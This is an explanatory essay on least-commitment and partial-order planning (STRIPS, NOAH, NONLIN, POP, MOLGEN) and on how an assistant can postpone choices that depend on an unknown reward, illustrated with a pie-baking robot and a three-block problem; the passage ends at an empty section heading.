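# Least-commitment planning and the postponement of choices that depend on an unknown reward

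## Planning, commitment and uncertainty about what is wanted

Least-commitment planning is a method in artificial intelligence that leaves each decision open until something forces it. A program that plans an errand this way records that picking up the keys must come before opening the door, but it doesn't set an order for two unrelated chores. Researchers developed the method from 1975 on, for programs that had a complete description of their world and an exact goal. More recent work on AI assistants contains an idea that looks much the same. An assistant that is unsure what a person wants can start with the work that every plausible wish would require, and leave the rest until it knows more.

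### Planning as search

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal that describes how things should be, and a set of available actions. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, devised the notation for actions that introductions to the subject still use. Their program, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was meant for a robot that moved between places and pushed boxes. A STRIPS action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. Anything on neither list stays as it was. This convention saved a lot of work. An earlier system, which planned by proving theorems in logic, needed extra axioms to establish that a box stays put while the robot drives somewhere else, and it might have to prove this again after every move.

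*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) uses the example of a person who wants to leave home with the keys to explain the scheme. The example is more useful with an umbrella, because nothing about the door depends on the umbrella.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get keys | inside | has keys | |
| Get umbrella | inside | has umbrella | |
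| Unlock door | inside, has keys, door locked | door unlocked | door locked |
| Leave | inside, door unlocked | outside | inside |

At the start, the person is inside with empty hands and the door is locked. The goal is to be outside with the keys and umbrella. In the simplest sense, a plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when the person takes it. One such plan is "get keys, unlock door, get umbrella, leave".

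Finding a plan takes search, and the most direct kind starts from the initial state, tries an action whose preconditions hold, works out the resulting state, and repeats. The number of options at a choice is the branching factor. Aiello and Georgievski's version of the errand has no umbrella but includes reverse actions such as dropping the keys. Its branching factor is one at the start (the person can only get the keys), two after that, and three once the door is open. If each of $n$ choices offers $b$ options, an unguided search may have to examine about $b^n$ sequences, which is feasible for an errand but not for many other problems. Aiello and Georgievski mention a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action of loading a container has 45 million versions.

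Some of the options make no progress toward the goal. A planner that adds a step to get the keys and then a step to drop them is back where it began, and it has to backtrack, that is, withdraw an earlier decision during planning and try another. Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, describe the usual mechanism. At every choice, the planner saves its position and the alternatives it has not tried. After a failure, it restores the last saved position and takes the next alternative. Backtracking can take a lot of computing time, but it changes nothing in the world because it happens before anyone carries out the plan.

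A planner can also treat the errand as a constraint satisfaction problem, which has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. Suppose there are four time slots. The variables are the four actions, each with the domain {1, 2, 3, 4}. No two actions can share a slot, getting the keys must precede unlocking, and both unlocking and getting the umbrella must precede leaving. Constraint propagation uses the constraints already fixed to rule out impossible options. Leaving has to follow the other three actions, so it must take slot 4. That leaves slots 2 and 3 for unlocking, 1 and 2 for getting the keys, and 1, 2 and 3 for getting the umbrella. The planner has narrowed all four domains without guessing. Plain backtracking, as Aiello and Georgievski point out, detects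 a conflict only after it has given a value to every variable in the constraint concerned. Propagation catches many conflicts earlier but requires extra computation after each assignment.

### Commitment

Three orders of the errand remain possible, with the umbrella coming before the keys, between the keys and the unlocking, or after the unlocking. A planner that works with complete sequences picks one of these. That choice is a commitment, which is a decision added to a plan that rules out some of its completions. A completion is a fully decided plan that agrees with everything the partial plan has fixed. Adding "keys before umbrella" reduces the number of completions from three to two, and adding "umbrella first" instead reduces it to one.

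Least commitment is the rule of making no commitment until a constraint or new information forces it. Here, a planner that follows the rule produces a partial-order plan, a set of actions with only some of their orderings fixed, which represents all three sequences. The textbook chapter *Partial-Order Planning* contrasts this with planners that must put one action before another "even if there is no particular reason" to do so. An order chosen without a reason can turn out to be wrong. Planners usually work through preconditions one at a time, so this one might consider the umbrella last and only then find that it is in a locked cupboard, whose key is on the same ring as the door key. The planner would have to backtrack if it had already put the umbrella first, but if it had left the order open, it would only need to add that the keys come before the umbrella.

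Usage of the term varies. Some researchers reserve "least commitment" for the order of steps, while Hendler and colleagues apply it to any aspect of a planner that settles on a choice only when constraints force it. The wider usage is more relevant to assistants, because some of their choices, such as which filling goes into a pie, are not about order. It also fits the history better, because STRIPS postponed some choices before 1975 to reduce search. STRIPS built plans from complete sequences of steps, but Nilsson and Fikes designed it so that it could apply an action such as "go from *a* to *x*" while *x* was still unspecified. This produced a family of possible states, one for each value of *x*. They expected searching among families to make the program more powerful and efficient, because there are fewer families than individual states.

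### Three things a plan can leave open

Part of a plan can be undecided for different reasons, and much of the apparent similarity between old planners and new assistants depends on which reason applies.

The postponed decision may be an open choice that belongs to the planner, such as the order of keys and umbrella. The planner already has all the relevant information, nobody will supply more, and any order that satisfies the constraints will do. This is the classical case, and the assumptions of classical planning explain why it came first. Aiello and Georgievski list among those assumptions that the planner knows the initial state completely, that every action has a single predictable result, that only the plan's own actions change the world, and that a plan either satisfies the goal or does not. Under these assumptions the facts and the goal are both certain, so the planner can postpone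 only its own choices.

A choice may depend on an unknown fact. Suppose a household robot has to undo a bolt under the sink but does not know the bolt's size. The size determines which wrench fits, and the robot can find it by looking at the bolt but not by further computation. Planners for this situation cannot assume complete knowledge and must include looking or measuring among their actions.

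An assistant may also postpone a choice because the reward is unknown, meaning that it does not know what the person wants. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, gives an example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and out of reach, and it does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry. Even a perfectly baked apple pie could be the wrong pie, and the robot could not find that out by inspecting the kitchen. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait until Alice comes home, ask her, and then put in the filling. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a strict form of this problem, in which the agent learns the true reward at a certain time and cannot find out anything about it sooner.

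### Rewards and the value of an action

Alice's pie does not fit the STRIPS mould well, because a STRIPS goal is one fixed condition that the planner knows. Work on assistants mostly uses rewards instead. A reward function attaches a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$, and when the person's wish is uncertain a parameter $\theta$ stands for the wish:

$$R(s, a; \theta)$$

In the kitchen example of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person and the robot both receive a reward of 1 if they prepare the recipe the person wants.

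A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state:

$$a = \pi(s)$$

A policy covers more than a sequence does. A sequence for the errand ends with leaving, but a policy also specifies what to do if the person is standing outside without the umbrella.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the total that a policy tries to make as large as possible is

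$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The value $Q$ of an action is the discounted total that follows from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that results, and if chance plays a part the second term becomes an average over the possible results.

In a small version of the pie example, $\gamma$ is 0.9, making the crust takes one step and earns nothing, and filling the pie ends the task with a reward of 1 for the right fruit and 0 for the wrong one. Suppose Alice wants cherry. Once the crust is ready, filling it with cherries has a $Q$ of 1 and filling it with apples has a $Q$ of 0. One step earlier, making the crust has a $Q$ of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while idling for a step and then making the crust has a $Q$ of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If Alice wants apple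 instead, the values of the two fillings swap but 0.9 and 0.81 stay the same, so making the crust is the best first action whichever fruit she wants.

With the same numbers, a robot that considers the three fruits equally likely and fills the crust at once can expect a reward of 1/3. If it waits $k$ steps for Alice's answer and then uses the right fruit, it gets $0.9^k$, which is about 0.35 after ten steps and 0.31 after eleven. Waiting is therefore better than guessing only if the answer comes within ten steps. Leaving the umbrella's place in the errand open caused no such loss, because the person was not standing in the hall in the meantime.

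*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined what researchers now call an assistance game, a shared task in which a person and an assistant have the same reward but only the person knows it. In two-phase reward learning, by contrast, the assistant learns the reward first and only then plans and acts on it. An assistant making Alice a pie this way could not have the crust ready before it had finished asking about the filling.

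### Is an unknown reward just another unknown fact?

One could object that what Alice wants is a fact like any other. A proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives this objection some support. It shows that an assistance game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker and a partly hidden state, where each hidden state is a pair of a world state and a value of $\theta$. Eight states of the kitchen and three possible wishes would make 24 hidden states. In that form, not knowing which fruit Alice wants is the same kind of ignorance as not knowing the size of a bolt.

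A person may act in ways that make their wishes easier to read, whereas a bolt does nothing to reveal its size. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it can be best for the person to accept less reward from an action in order to tell the robot more, and that an assistant which assumes all behaviour is simply efficient will then learn less than it could. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that what the assistant should conclude from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what the person would have done under other wishes. If Alice always leaves her favourite fruit on the counter as a hint, cherries on the counter show that she likes cherries best, but they are very weak evidence if she shops at random. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) also allows the preference to change from one round to the next, though many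 ordinary facts change too, so this is a weaker ground for distinguishing wishes from facts. The reduction gives good reason to expect that techniques for unknown facts will carry over to unknown rewards, but no such reason for techniques that planners developed for open choices, where there is nothing hidden to find out.

### The question

Partial-order planners and the pie-baking robot both commit to what is settled and postpone the rest, but it is much less clear whether they follow the same principle for the same reason. A classical planner postpones a decision because choosing early could mean more searching, and it can finish the whole plan before execution begins. The robot postpones choosing the filling because it expects to learn something from Alice, and it will already have used the flour by the time it does.

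The answer matters more if the principle is useful to agents that learn their behaviour. A partial-order planner keeps an explicit record of what it has not yet decided, which a program can check and a person can read, but a trained network may not contain one. There may also be too many possible rewards to list. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a few earlier studies of assistance games had worked with about ten possible rewards or fewer, whereas its own building task has roughly $10^{400}$. No program can check that many rewards one by one to find an action that suits them all, so a learned agent that postpones choices well would need another method.

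## How a partial-order planner postpones decisions

### From an arbitrary order to no order

Planners of the early 1970s ordered the parts of a goal before working out how the parts would affect each other. Several relied on a rule that Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, calls the linear assumption. Under this rule, a planner with no information about order treats the parts as independent, takes them in any order, and repairs the plan if they clash. In Cohen's example, the goal is to paint a ladder and a ceiling. A planner that starts with the ladder has to backtrack when it reaches the ceiling, because nobody can stand on a freshly painted ladder.

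Earl Sacerdoti, who worked at the institute that had produced STRIPS, made the opposite assumption in NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), a program that left the parts of a goal unordered until it had a reason to order them. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, gave the aim as "avoiding premature commitments to a particular order", and Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, counts NOAH as the first planner to represent plans this way. NOAH started with a single node for the whole task and replaced it with more detailed ones. For example, "make coffee" became boiling water, grinding the coffee, filling the filter and pouring, at first in no order. After each round of expansion, procedures called critics searched for any action that would destroy something another action needed, and put the two in a safe order. On the painting job, a critic would find that painting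 the ladder makes it unusable and would put the ceiling first, without having to undo an earlier choice of order.

A clash between two actions often has two safe solutions, but NOAH tried only one and kept no record of the other, so it could not go back and try it. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, reports that this left NOAH unable to solve even some simple block-pushing tasks. NOAH also treated every effect of an action as if the plan depended on it. It therefore resolved harmless clashes, and in doing so it could rule out a good plan.

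Austin Tate's own planner, NONLIN, which he built at the University of Edinburgh, kept both solutions and recorded which effects mattered. For a house-building job, it recorded that the scaffolding had to be up at step 6 and that step 4 put it up. This is a causal link, a record that one action supplies a condition another action needs. An action that takes down scaffolding matters only if it could fall between steps 4 and 6. With these records, NONLIN needed to order two actions only if one supplied a condition for the other, or if one would otherwise destroy a condition while another action relied on it.

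Tate's house-building example, a decorating task with six jobs, also shows how much a plan can leave open. Pouring the basement floor, laying the finished flooring, doing the carpentry and varnishing the floors must happen in that order. Plastering must come before the finished flooring, and painting before the varnishing. Of the 720 possible orders, ten meet these constraints, because the plastering and the basement floor can swap places and the painting can go in any of five positions before the varnishing. Tate (1976), in *Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-Linear Planner*, explains that he kept all ten because a separate program would later allocate time and resources, and it could do this best if the network contained no unnecessary orderings. Two unordered jobs could then go in either order or run at the same time.

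### A plan in three parts

NOAH and NONLIN were large programs with many features. Later researchers reduced the central idea to a short algorithm, and *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* still presents it as the foundation of the traditional way to create a partial-order plan. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) traces this framework to Weld's work of 1994. The simplest version, POP (for partial-order planning), represents a plan as a triple:

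$$\langle A, O, L \rangle$$

$A$ is a set of actions, $O$ is a set of ordering constraints such as $A_1 < A_2$, and $L$ is a set of causal links. A link has the form

$$A_p \xrightarrow{\;Q\;} A_c$$

where $A_p$ is the action that supplies condition $Q$ and $A_c$ is the action that needs it.

The errand with the keys and umbrella contains both of Tate's reasons for an ordering. Getting the keys supplies "has keys" to unlocking the door, so there is a link between the two and the keys come first. Getting the umbrella does not supply anything that leaving requires. But leaving makes "inside" false, and the person has to be inside to get the umbrella. Leaving is therefore a threat, an action that could fall between the two ends of a causal link and destroy the condition. In symbols, an action $A_t$ threatens the link above if it makes $Q$ false and $O$ still allows

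$$A_p < A_t < A_c$$

A planner can remove a threat by moving the threatening action out of this interval. Demotion puts it before the supplier, $A_t < A_p$, and promotion puts it after the action that needs the condition, $A_c < A_t$. The start of the errand supplies "Inside", and nothing can come before the start, so only promotion works and the umbrella has to come before leaving. No link or threat connects the umbrella with the keys or the unlocking, so three orders of the errand remain.

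### The POP algorithm

POP begins with a null plan that contains two artificial actions. Start has no preconditions, and its effects are all the facts that hold in the initial state. End has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal. The only ordering is Start < End, and $L$ is empty. The planner also keeps an agenda of conditions that have no supplier yet, which at first holds just the parts of the goal. It then repeats the following steps:

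1. If the agenda is empty, return the plan.
2. Select a condition $Q$ from the agenda, along with the action $A_{need}$ that needs it.
3. Choose an action $A_{add}$ that makes $Q$ true. This can be a new action or one already in the plan, provided that it can still come before $A_{need}$. Add the causal link from $A_{add}$ to $A_{need}$ and the constraint $A_{add} < A_{need}$. A new action must also come after Start and before End.
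4. Remove $Q$ from the agenda. If $A_{add}$ is new, add its preconditions to the agenda.
5. Check every link for threats, and remove each threat by demotion or promotion. If neither is consistent with $O$, this attempt has failed and the planner backtracks.
6. Return to step 1 with the new plan.

A plan's flaws are its conditions without a supplier and its unresolved threats, and POP finishes when there are none. Every order of the actions that agrees with $O$ then solves the problem. POP is sound, meaning that any plan it returns works. It is also complete, meaning that if a plan exists, some series of choices in steps 3 and 5 leads to one.

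POP adds ordering constraints only in steps 3 and 5, which correspond to Tate's two reasons. It postpones ordering decisions because no other step orders actions. Step 5 sometimes allows both demotion and promotion, and then POP has to guess and keep the other option in case the guess fails.

### The Sussman anomaly

A problem with three blocks was a major motivation for this design. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

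The goal has two parts, "A on B" and "B on C", and a planner that completes either part before starting the other has to undo that part to achieve the other. If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A, which leaves A at the bottom of the pile. If it begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, and then B cannot move because A is on it. According to Chapman, Allen Brown found the problem, but it is named after Gerald Sussman, whose planner HACKER could solve it only with what Sussman called a "hack".

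POP needs three moves: B from the table to C, A from the table to B, and C from A to the table. The table shows one way POP can find them, and its last column counts the orders still possible for the moves in the plan so far.

| Condition | Supplier | Threat and constraint | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on C, for End | new action: move B | none | 1 |
| B clear, for moving B | Start | none | 1 |
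| A on B, for End | new action: move A | moving A would cover B, so A moves after B | 2, then 1 |
| C clear and B on table, for moving B; B clear and A on table, for moving A | Start | none | 1 |
| A clear, for moving A | new action: move C | none | 2 |
| C on A and C clear, for moving C | Start | moving B would cover C, so B moves after C | 1 |

When POP adds the move of A in the third row, nothing requires this move to come before or after the move of B, so POP only places both between Start and End. Then it checks the links. B has to be clear when the robot moves it, and Start supplies that condition. Moving A onto B would make the condition false, and nothing yet prevents this from happening before B moves. Demotion would put the move of A before Start, which is impossible, so POP has to use promotion and put it after the move of B.

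POP adds the move of C to clear A, so C must move before A, but the order of B and C is still open. If B moved first, it would land on C and C could no longer move. POP detects this as a threat to the link that supplies "C clear" from Start. Promotion is again the only option, so the blocks move in the order C, B, A.

This plan is completely ordered because only one sequence of three moves solves the problem. Postponement helped only during planning, when it let POP add the moves in an order quite different from the one in which the robot will make them; POP added the robot's first move last. A planner that put the first move it chose at the start of the plan would have had to undo that choice.

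### What holds in every completion

Before POP dealt with the last threat, its plan contained all three moves and required A to move last. This left two completions, "B, C, A" and "C, B, A". C is clear when its turn comes in the second, but in the first, B is already on top of it. Chapman, whose planner TWEAK was a mathematical reconstruction of earlier work, used two terms from logic to describe facts that may hold in some completions and fail in others. A statement is necessarily true if it is true in every completion, and possibly true if it is true in at least one. In the three-block plan, "A moves last" was necessarily true, whereas "C is clear when its turn comes" was only possibly true. Planning ends when the plan necessarily solves the problem, meaning that every completion solves it.

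If only the order of the actions is undecided, each completion is a linearization, a sequence of all the plan's actions that respects its constraints. Three actions with no constraints have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 linearizations. Requiring the first action to precede the third leaves three, and requiring the second to precede the third as well leaves two. Ten unordered actions have 3,628,800 linearizations, so a planner can't check what is necessarily true in a large plan by going through all its completions.

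Chapman found a test that does not require listing every possible order of the actions. When a plan has no open variables, a fact is necessarily true at a given point if two conditions hold. First, the fact is true at the start, or an action that certainly comes before that point makes it true. Second, if any action that might come before that point makes the fact false, another action certainly makes it true again after that action and before that point. Suppose a plan has one action that locks a door and two that unlock it. One unlocking must come after the locking, but the plan has not settled whether the other comes before or after it. The door is necessarily unlocked at the end.

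POP simply chooses one supplier for each condition and resolves every threat to the link between them. This is enough to make the condition necessarily true, so POP never has to check whether it might have been true anyway. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, point out that several researchers had confused checking a finished plan with building one. Checking a plan requires a test that recognises every way a condition can be true, but a planner can use a narrower test as long as its search tries all the alternatives.

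Kambhampati and Nau also found that Chapman had wrongly assumed that the test for "possibly true" was the test for "necessarily true" with the words "possibly" and "necessarily" swapped. For example, a plan might have two unordered actions, lighting a candle and lighting a stove, in a house with only one match. One action lights the stove and none puts it out, so Chapman's test classifies "the stove is lit at the end" as possibly true. But whichever action comes first uses up the match, which makes the other impossible. The plan cannot be completed in either order, so no fact can be true at its end.

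Leaving an order open therefore doesn't guarantee that any order works. POP would reject the match plan, because each action threatens the other's link to the match. To protect both links, the planner would have to put lighting the candle and lighting the stove each before the other, which is impossible. It would have to backtrack and find a second source of fire, if there is one.

### Why POP has fewer options at each choice

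A planner can also search backwards from the goal without partial orders. Regression search does this by building a complete sequence of actions, starting with the last. It selects an action that achieves part of the goal, works out what must be true just before that action, makes this the new goal, and repeats until the initial state satisfies the goal.

In the three-block problem, regression search must begin by picking the last move. Putting A on B is a good choice. Putting B on C also achieves part of the goal, but it cannot be the last move, because A would already have to be on B, and B must be clear to be moved. The planner has to try both moves because choosing which part of the goal to work on also determines when the resulting action will happen.

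POP separates these two decisions. It also has to select a condition in step 2, but it never needs to backtrack over that selection. Every condition on the agenda eventually needs a supplier, so working on "A on B" first does not exclude anything that working on "B on C" first would have allowed. POP only has to save the alternative suppliers for the selected condition. If five conditions are open and each has two possible suppliers, regression search has ten options and POP has two. In general, the branching factor is divided by the average number of open conditions.

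The selection still affects speed, since one condition may expose a dead end at once and another only after a long search. POP also makes more choices than regression search, which makes one for each action in the plan. POP makes one for each condition, and sometimes another for a threat. The three-block plan has three moves but ten conditions. In the $b^n$ estimate of search effort, POP therefore has a smaller $b$ but a larger $n$. The smaller $b$ usually matters more, though the gain varies by problem.

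### Postponing the choice of objects and suppliers

The same method works for decisions other than ordering. When the plan required B to be on C, POP added the action "move B from the table to C". It could equally have considered moving B from A to C, and in a world with ten blocks, B could have come from nine places. There is no reason to choose among them at that stage, because the goal concerns only where B ends up.

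A planner with variables instead adds "move B from ?x to C", where ?x stands for a place it has not chosen yet, so the nine options become one. The action has the precondition "B on ?x", which goes on the agenda like any other. When the planner reaches it, Start can supply "B on the table", which forces ?x to be the table. The plan now needs a fourth part, a set of binding constraints, each requiring two terms to be the same or different. STRIPS could also leave a place open in this way, but it could not leave the order of actions open as this planner can.

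Variables make threats harder to recognise. Suppose the plan contains an action that puts some block on ?y, and a link requires B to be clear. The action threatens the link only if ?y turns out to be B. The planner could rule this out immediately by requiring ?y to be different from B, but that would also be a commitment. POP instead waits until the binding constraints force ?y to be B before demoting or promoting the action. Because this could leave a threat undetected, POP cannot accept a plan until every variable has a definite value.

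The early planners postponed choices of objects less consistently than choices of order. Cohen describes how NOAH used a placeholder when it had no clear choice of object, such as where to put C after taking it off A. But Tate (1983) wrote in *The Less Obvious Side of NONLIN* that NOAH and NONLIN would choose early among the objects that met a restriction, and that the later planners DEVISER and SIPE improved on them by letting restrictions accumulate.

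A planner can postpone one kind of decision while settling another early. With suppliers, it was NONLIN that postponed the choice. If several actions could each supply a condition, NONLIN recorded all of them and chose only when a clash forced it to. POP picks one supplier immediately and protects that link, even if another action in the plan would supply the condition just as well, and it may then add an ordering that the plan doesn't need.

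### Complete knowledge and a fixed goal

The variable ?x differs from the unknown size of the bolt under the sink because the planner already has the information it needs to bind ?x. B's position is among the effects of Start, and the planner can use that fact at any point but has not yet done so. If B's position were unknown, Start could not list it, and POP could not represent that it was unknown. POP treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so it would infer that B was neither on the table nor on any block.

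The goal is just as fixed, because it consists of End's preconditions, which are in the null plan. Some later versions of the algorithm, such as UCPOP, accept preconditions that contain "or". A robot could then plan for "apple pie or cherry pie", but either pie would satisfy that goal, so the planner could choose whichever was easier to make. Alice wants a particular pie, and the robot does not know which, so an "or" in the goal would give the robot the wrong problem to solve.

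POP also finishes planning before anyone carries out an action. NOAH was somewhat more flexible because it was designed to guide a person through tasks such as assembling an air compressor. Sacerdoti (1975) explains in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* that it could give broad instructions to a skilled person and detailed ones to a novice. It could also resume planning in the middle of the job if the person needed more detail than the plan contained or something unexpected happened. However, the goal stayed the same throughout, and NOAH did not leave orderings open to wait for new information.

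## What forces a decision, and what happens when nothing does

A planner that postpones a decision still has to make it before the plan is finished. POP picks the next flaw from its agenda, but the basic algorithm has no rule for which flaws are ready and which should wait. MOLGEN, an earlier program that Mark Stefik wrote at Stanford University to plan molecular genetics experiments, did have such rules. It kept track of which decisions it had postponed, what each was waiting for, and when waiting had become pointless.

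### Constraints in place of choices

*Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) describes how MOLGEN planned an experiment, first reported by geneticists in 1977, to get bacteria to produce rat insulin. A laboratory does this by joining the insulin gene to a vector, a DNA molecule that copies itself and can carry genes into bacteria, and then letting the bacteria absorb the vector. The goal did not specify which bacterium or vector to use.

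MOLGEN first sketched the plan as two abstract steps, merging the gene with a vector and merging the vector with a bacterium. Then it replaced these with specific laboratory operations. The operation for the second merge works only if the bacterium and the vector are compatible. MOLGEN recorded this requirement as a constraint and left both choices open, because later parts of the plan might have needed a different pair from the one it would have picked at once. Stefik calls this constraint formulation. The constraint is still a commitment, because it rules out some pairs, but it commits MOLGEN to much less than choosing a pair would.

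MOLGEN's simulation of the operation showed that some bacteria would fail to absorb the vector. It had only one suitable method for removing them, killing them with an antibiotic, so it added that step. Several antibiotics were available, and MOLGEN left that choice open, with the constraints that bacteria carrying the vector must resist the antibiotic and the others must not.

Constraint propagation then carried these requirements to an earlier part of the plan. Both groups of bacteria are of the same type, so only the vector can make one group resistant. The plan builds that vector from an original vector and the insulin gene, which confers no resistance, so the original vector must carry a gene for resistance to whichever antibiotic is used.

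Constraint satisfaction is the search for objects that meet all the constraints added so far. MOLGEN could choose from 3 bacteria, 4 vectors, 9 antibiotics and 32 DNA-cutting enzymes, or 3,456 combinations. The table shows how many remained as constraints accumulated. The linker in the last row is a short piece of DNA that attaches the gene to the vector.

| Constraint added | Combinations left |
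|---|---|
| None | 3,456 |
| Bacterium and vector are compatible | 1,152 |
| Vector carries a gene for resistance to the antibiotic | 160 |
| Enzyme can cut the vector | 21 |
| Enzyme does not cut the resistance gene | 10 |
| Enzyme can cut the linker | 4 |

All four remaining solutions use the bacterium *E. coli* and the same enzyme, and one of them is the combination the geneticists had reported. The choice of enzyme was less inevitable than this agreement suggests, because MOLGEN's knowledge base contained only one linker. Stefik acknowledges that a full set would have left more solutions. A gap in a planner's knowledge can therefore force a decision that would be open in a real laboratory.

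### Focus, Resume, Guess and Undo

MOLGEN treats each piece of planning work, such as refining an operation or propagating a constraint, as a step that it can suspend and restart. *Planning and Meta-Planning* (Stefik, 1981) describes four strategy operators that control these steps. The operators form a state machine, in which the outcome of one determines which runs next.

| Operator | What it does | What follows |
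|---|---|---|
| Focus | Looks for new work in the plan and carries it out, suspending any step that has too little information | Resume, when there is no new work |
| Resume | Restarts suspended steps that now have enough information | Focus, or Guess if nothing can restart |
| Guess | Makes the most promising choice among the suspended steps | Focus |
| Undo | Withdraws a guess when some step has no acceptable option left | More planning, or an apology and a halt if there is no guess to withdraw |

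One of the steps MOLGEN suspended in the insulin experiment was the propagation of a constraint that the enzyme matching the cut ends of the vector must not cut the insulin gene. MOLGEN propagates constraints backwards in time through the plan, but the plan did not yet contain an operation in which the enzyme would cut anything, so MOLGEN could not propagate this one. Other steps later added Cleave, the operation that cuts DNA with an enzyme, and Resume then restarted the propagation.

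The information that ended this wait came from another part of the plan. MOLGEN only simulated experiments and never received a laboratory result, so all its "new" information consisted of consequences it had not yet derived. Stefik lists feedback from real experiments as a topic for further research.

Focus and Resume make up what Stefik calls the least-commitment cycle. While MOLGEN stays in this cycle, it changes the plan only in ways that the existing plan and constraints require. If several laboratory operations would serve, it lists them and suspends the step. It gives a variable a value only when a single value satisfies the constraints. MOLGEN therefore never has to withdraw these changes, and it narrows the set of possible plans without ruling out any that would have worked.

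Within the cycle, a bad order of work wastes effort without causing mistakes. This was tested when a programming error made MOLGEN apply its priorities backwards for a time, so that it tried the least urgent kind of step first. It started many steps, suspended them at once for lack of information and resumed them later. This version never finished a plan, but as far as Stefik could tell, the decisions it did make were correct.

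The guarantee depends on the genetics knowledge encoded in MOLGEN. If that knowledge is insufficient to formulate a constraint, MOLGEN can propose an experiment that fails in the laboratory, and nothing in the cycle will reveal the error. Failing to propagate a constraint is less serious, since MOLGEN may still find a correct plan after extra backtracking, though the backtracking can take so long that it never finishes.

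The cycle gets stuck when every suspended step still has more than one option and no step can narrow another's options. Guess then computes a numerical estimate, for each suspended step, of how useful it would be to commit to one of its options. The step with the highest estimate goes ahead, and MOLGEN returns to Focus after this single guess because one commitment may be enough to restart propagation. For example, if no object in stock satisfies a constraint, MOLGEN suspends the search for one. Once it has nothing else to do, it may guess and make building the object a new goal.

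A guess can be wrong, so the program may need to backtrack. When a step has no options left, Undo looks for a guessed step whose output went into it and removes the guessed step's effects. Stefik describes this part of the program as primitive. It can't trace all the consequences of a withdrawn guess, and it doesn't check that withdrawing the guess has solved the problem.

According to Stefik, the amount of guessing measures missing knowledge, since a planner with more knowledge of how constraints arise and spread needs to guess less. That is plausible for knowledge about constraints, but other knowledge can lead to more guessing. With more linkers in its knowledge base, MOLGEN would have had more acceptable solutions and more choices that no constraint could settle. Its four solutions to the insulin problem already satisfied every constraint it had. If all four work, choosing one is a harmless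 guess, made without a reason to prefer it. Stefik also accepts that when almost any plan would work, it may be better to guess early and avoid the bookkeeping.

### The dispute over HACKER's bugs

MOLGEN's two methods correspond to the two sides of an argument from the 1970s. Sussman's HACKER relied on the linear assumption and repaired its plans when their parts conflicted. Sacerdoti's NOAH postponed ordering the parts and solved some of the problems that were difficult for HACKER.

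Sacerdoti concluded that HACKER wasted work by repeatedly building a wrong plan and revising it into another that might also be wrong. In his view, the bugs came from premature decisions, and a program that delayed judgment would avoid much of that work. Sussman, and later Ira Goldstein, doubted that least commitment was so powerful. A designer facing a complex problem has to make inferences that are reasonable but sometimes incorrect, and Goldstein wrote that "many bugs are just manifestations of creative thinking".

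Stefik proposes a compromise between the two views. A planner can avoid bugs as long as constraints settle every decision, but bugs become inevitable once it has to guess. This fits the records of both HACKER and NOAH, since NOAH also had to guess when a clash had two safe solutions. But the evidence for the compromise is thin. MOLGEN planned only a few experiments, and Stefik did not compare it with a version that guessed early. He also believed that workable plans in genetics are rare, which would make an early guess unusually likely to fail. HACKER's approach would look better in a field where most first attempts succeed or are easy to repair.

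### Forced decisions in later planners

POP has no separate guessing stage. It guesses whenever the flaw it has selected has several possible repairs, so the amount of guessing depends on the order in which it takes up the flaws. Pollack, Joslin and Paolucci (1997), in *Flaw Selection Strategies For Partial-Order Planning*, compare rules for this order with the help of a quantity called repair cost, which is the number of ways to repair a flaw. For a condition without a supplier it is

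$$R = I + S + N$$

where $I$ counts matching facts in the initial state, $S$ counts matching effects of actions that are already in the plan and can still come early enough, and $N$ counts matching effects of new actions that the planner could add. A definite threat has a repair cost of at most two, for demotion and promotion, and existing orderings may block one or both.

In the three-block problem, just after the planner has added the move of B onto C, "A on B" has a repair cost of one because only a new move can achieve it. "B clear" has a repair cost of two because either the initial state or a new action that takes a block off B could supply it. The planner can add the move of A without guessing, but it has to choose how to achieve "B clear".

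If a flaw has no possible repair, the partial plan is a dead end and the planner can discard it immediately. If a flaw has only one, the decision is forced. Gerevini and Schubert (1996), in *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners*, call this single repair a "zero-commitment" refinement. Every condition eventually needs a supplier, so if only one action can supply it, every successful completion contains that action, and adding it early rules out none of them. Adding it may also bring in orderings and bindings that eliminate repairs for other flaws, and so leave another flaw with only one, much as one propagated constraint leads to another in MOLGEN.

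Waiting affects threats and unmet conditions differently. As the plan grows, the number of ways to repair a threat can only fall, and some threats disappear. The number of ways to meet a condition can fall too, but it can also rise when the planner adds an action that happens to supply the condition.

### Which flaw to take when none is forced

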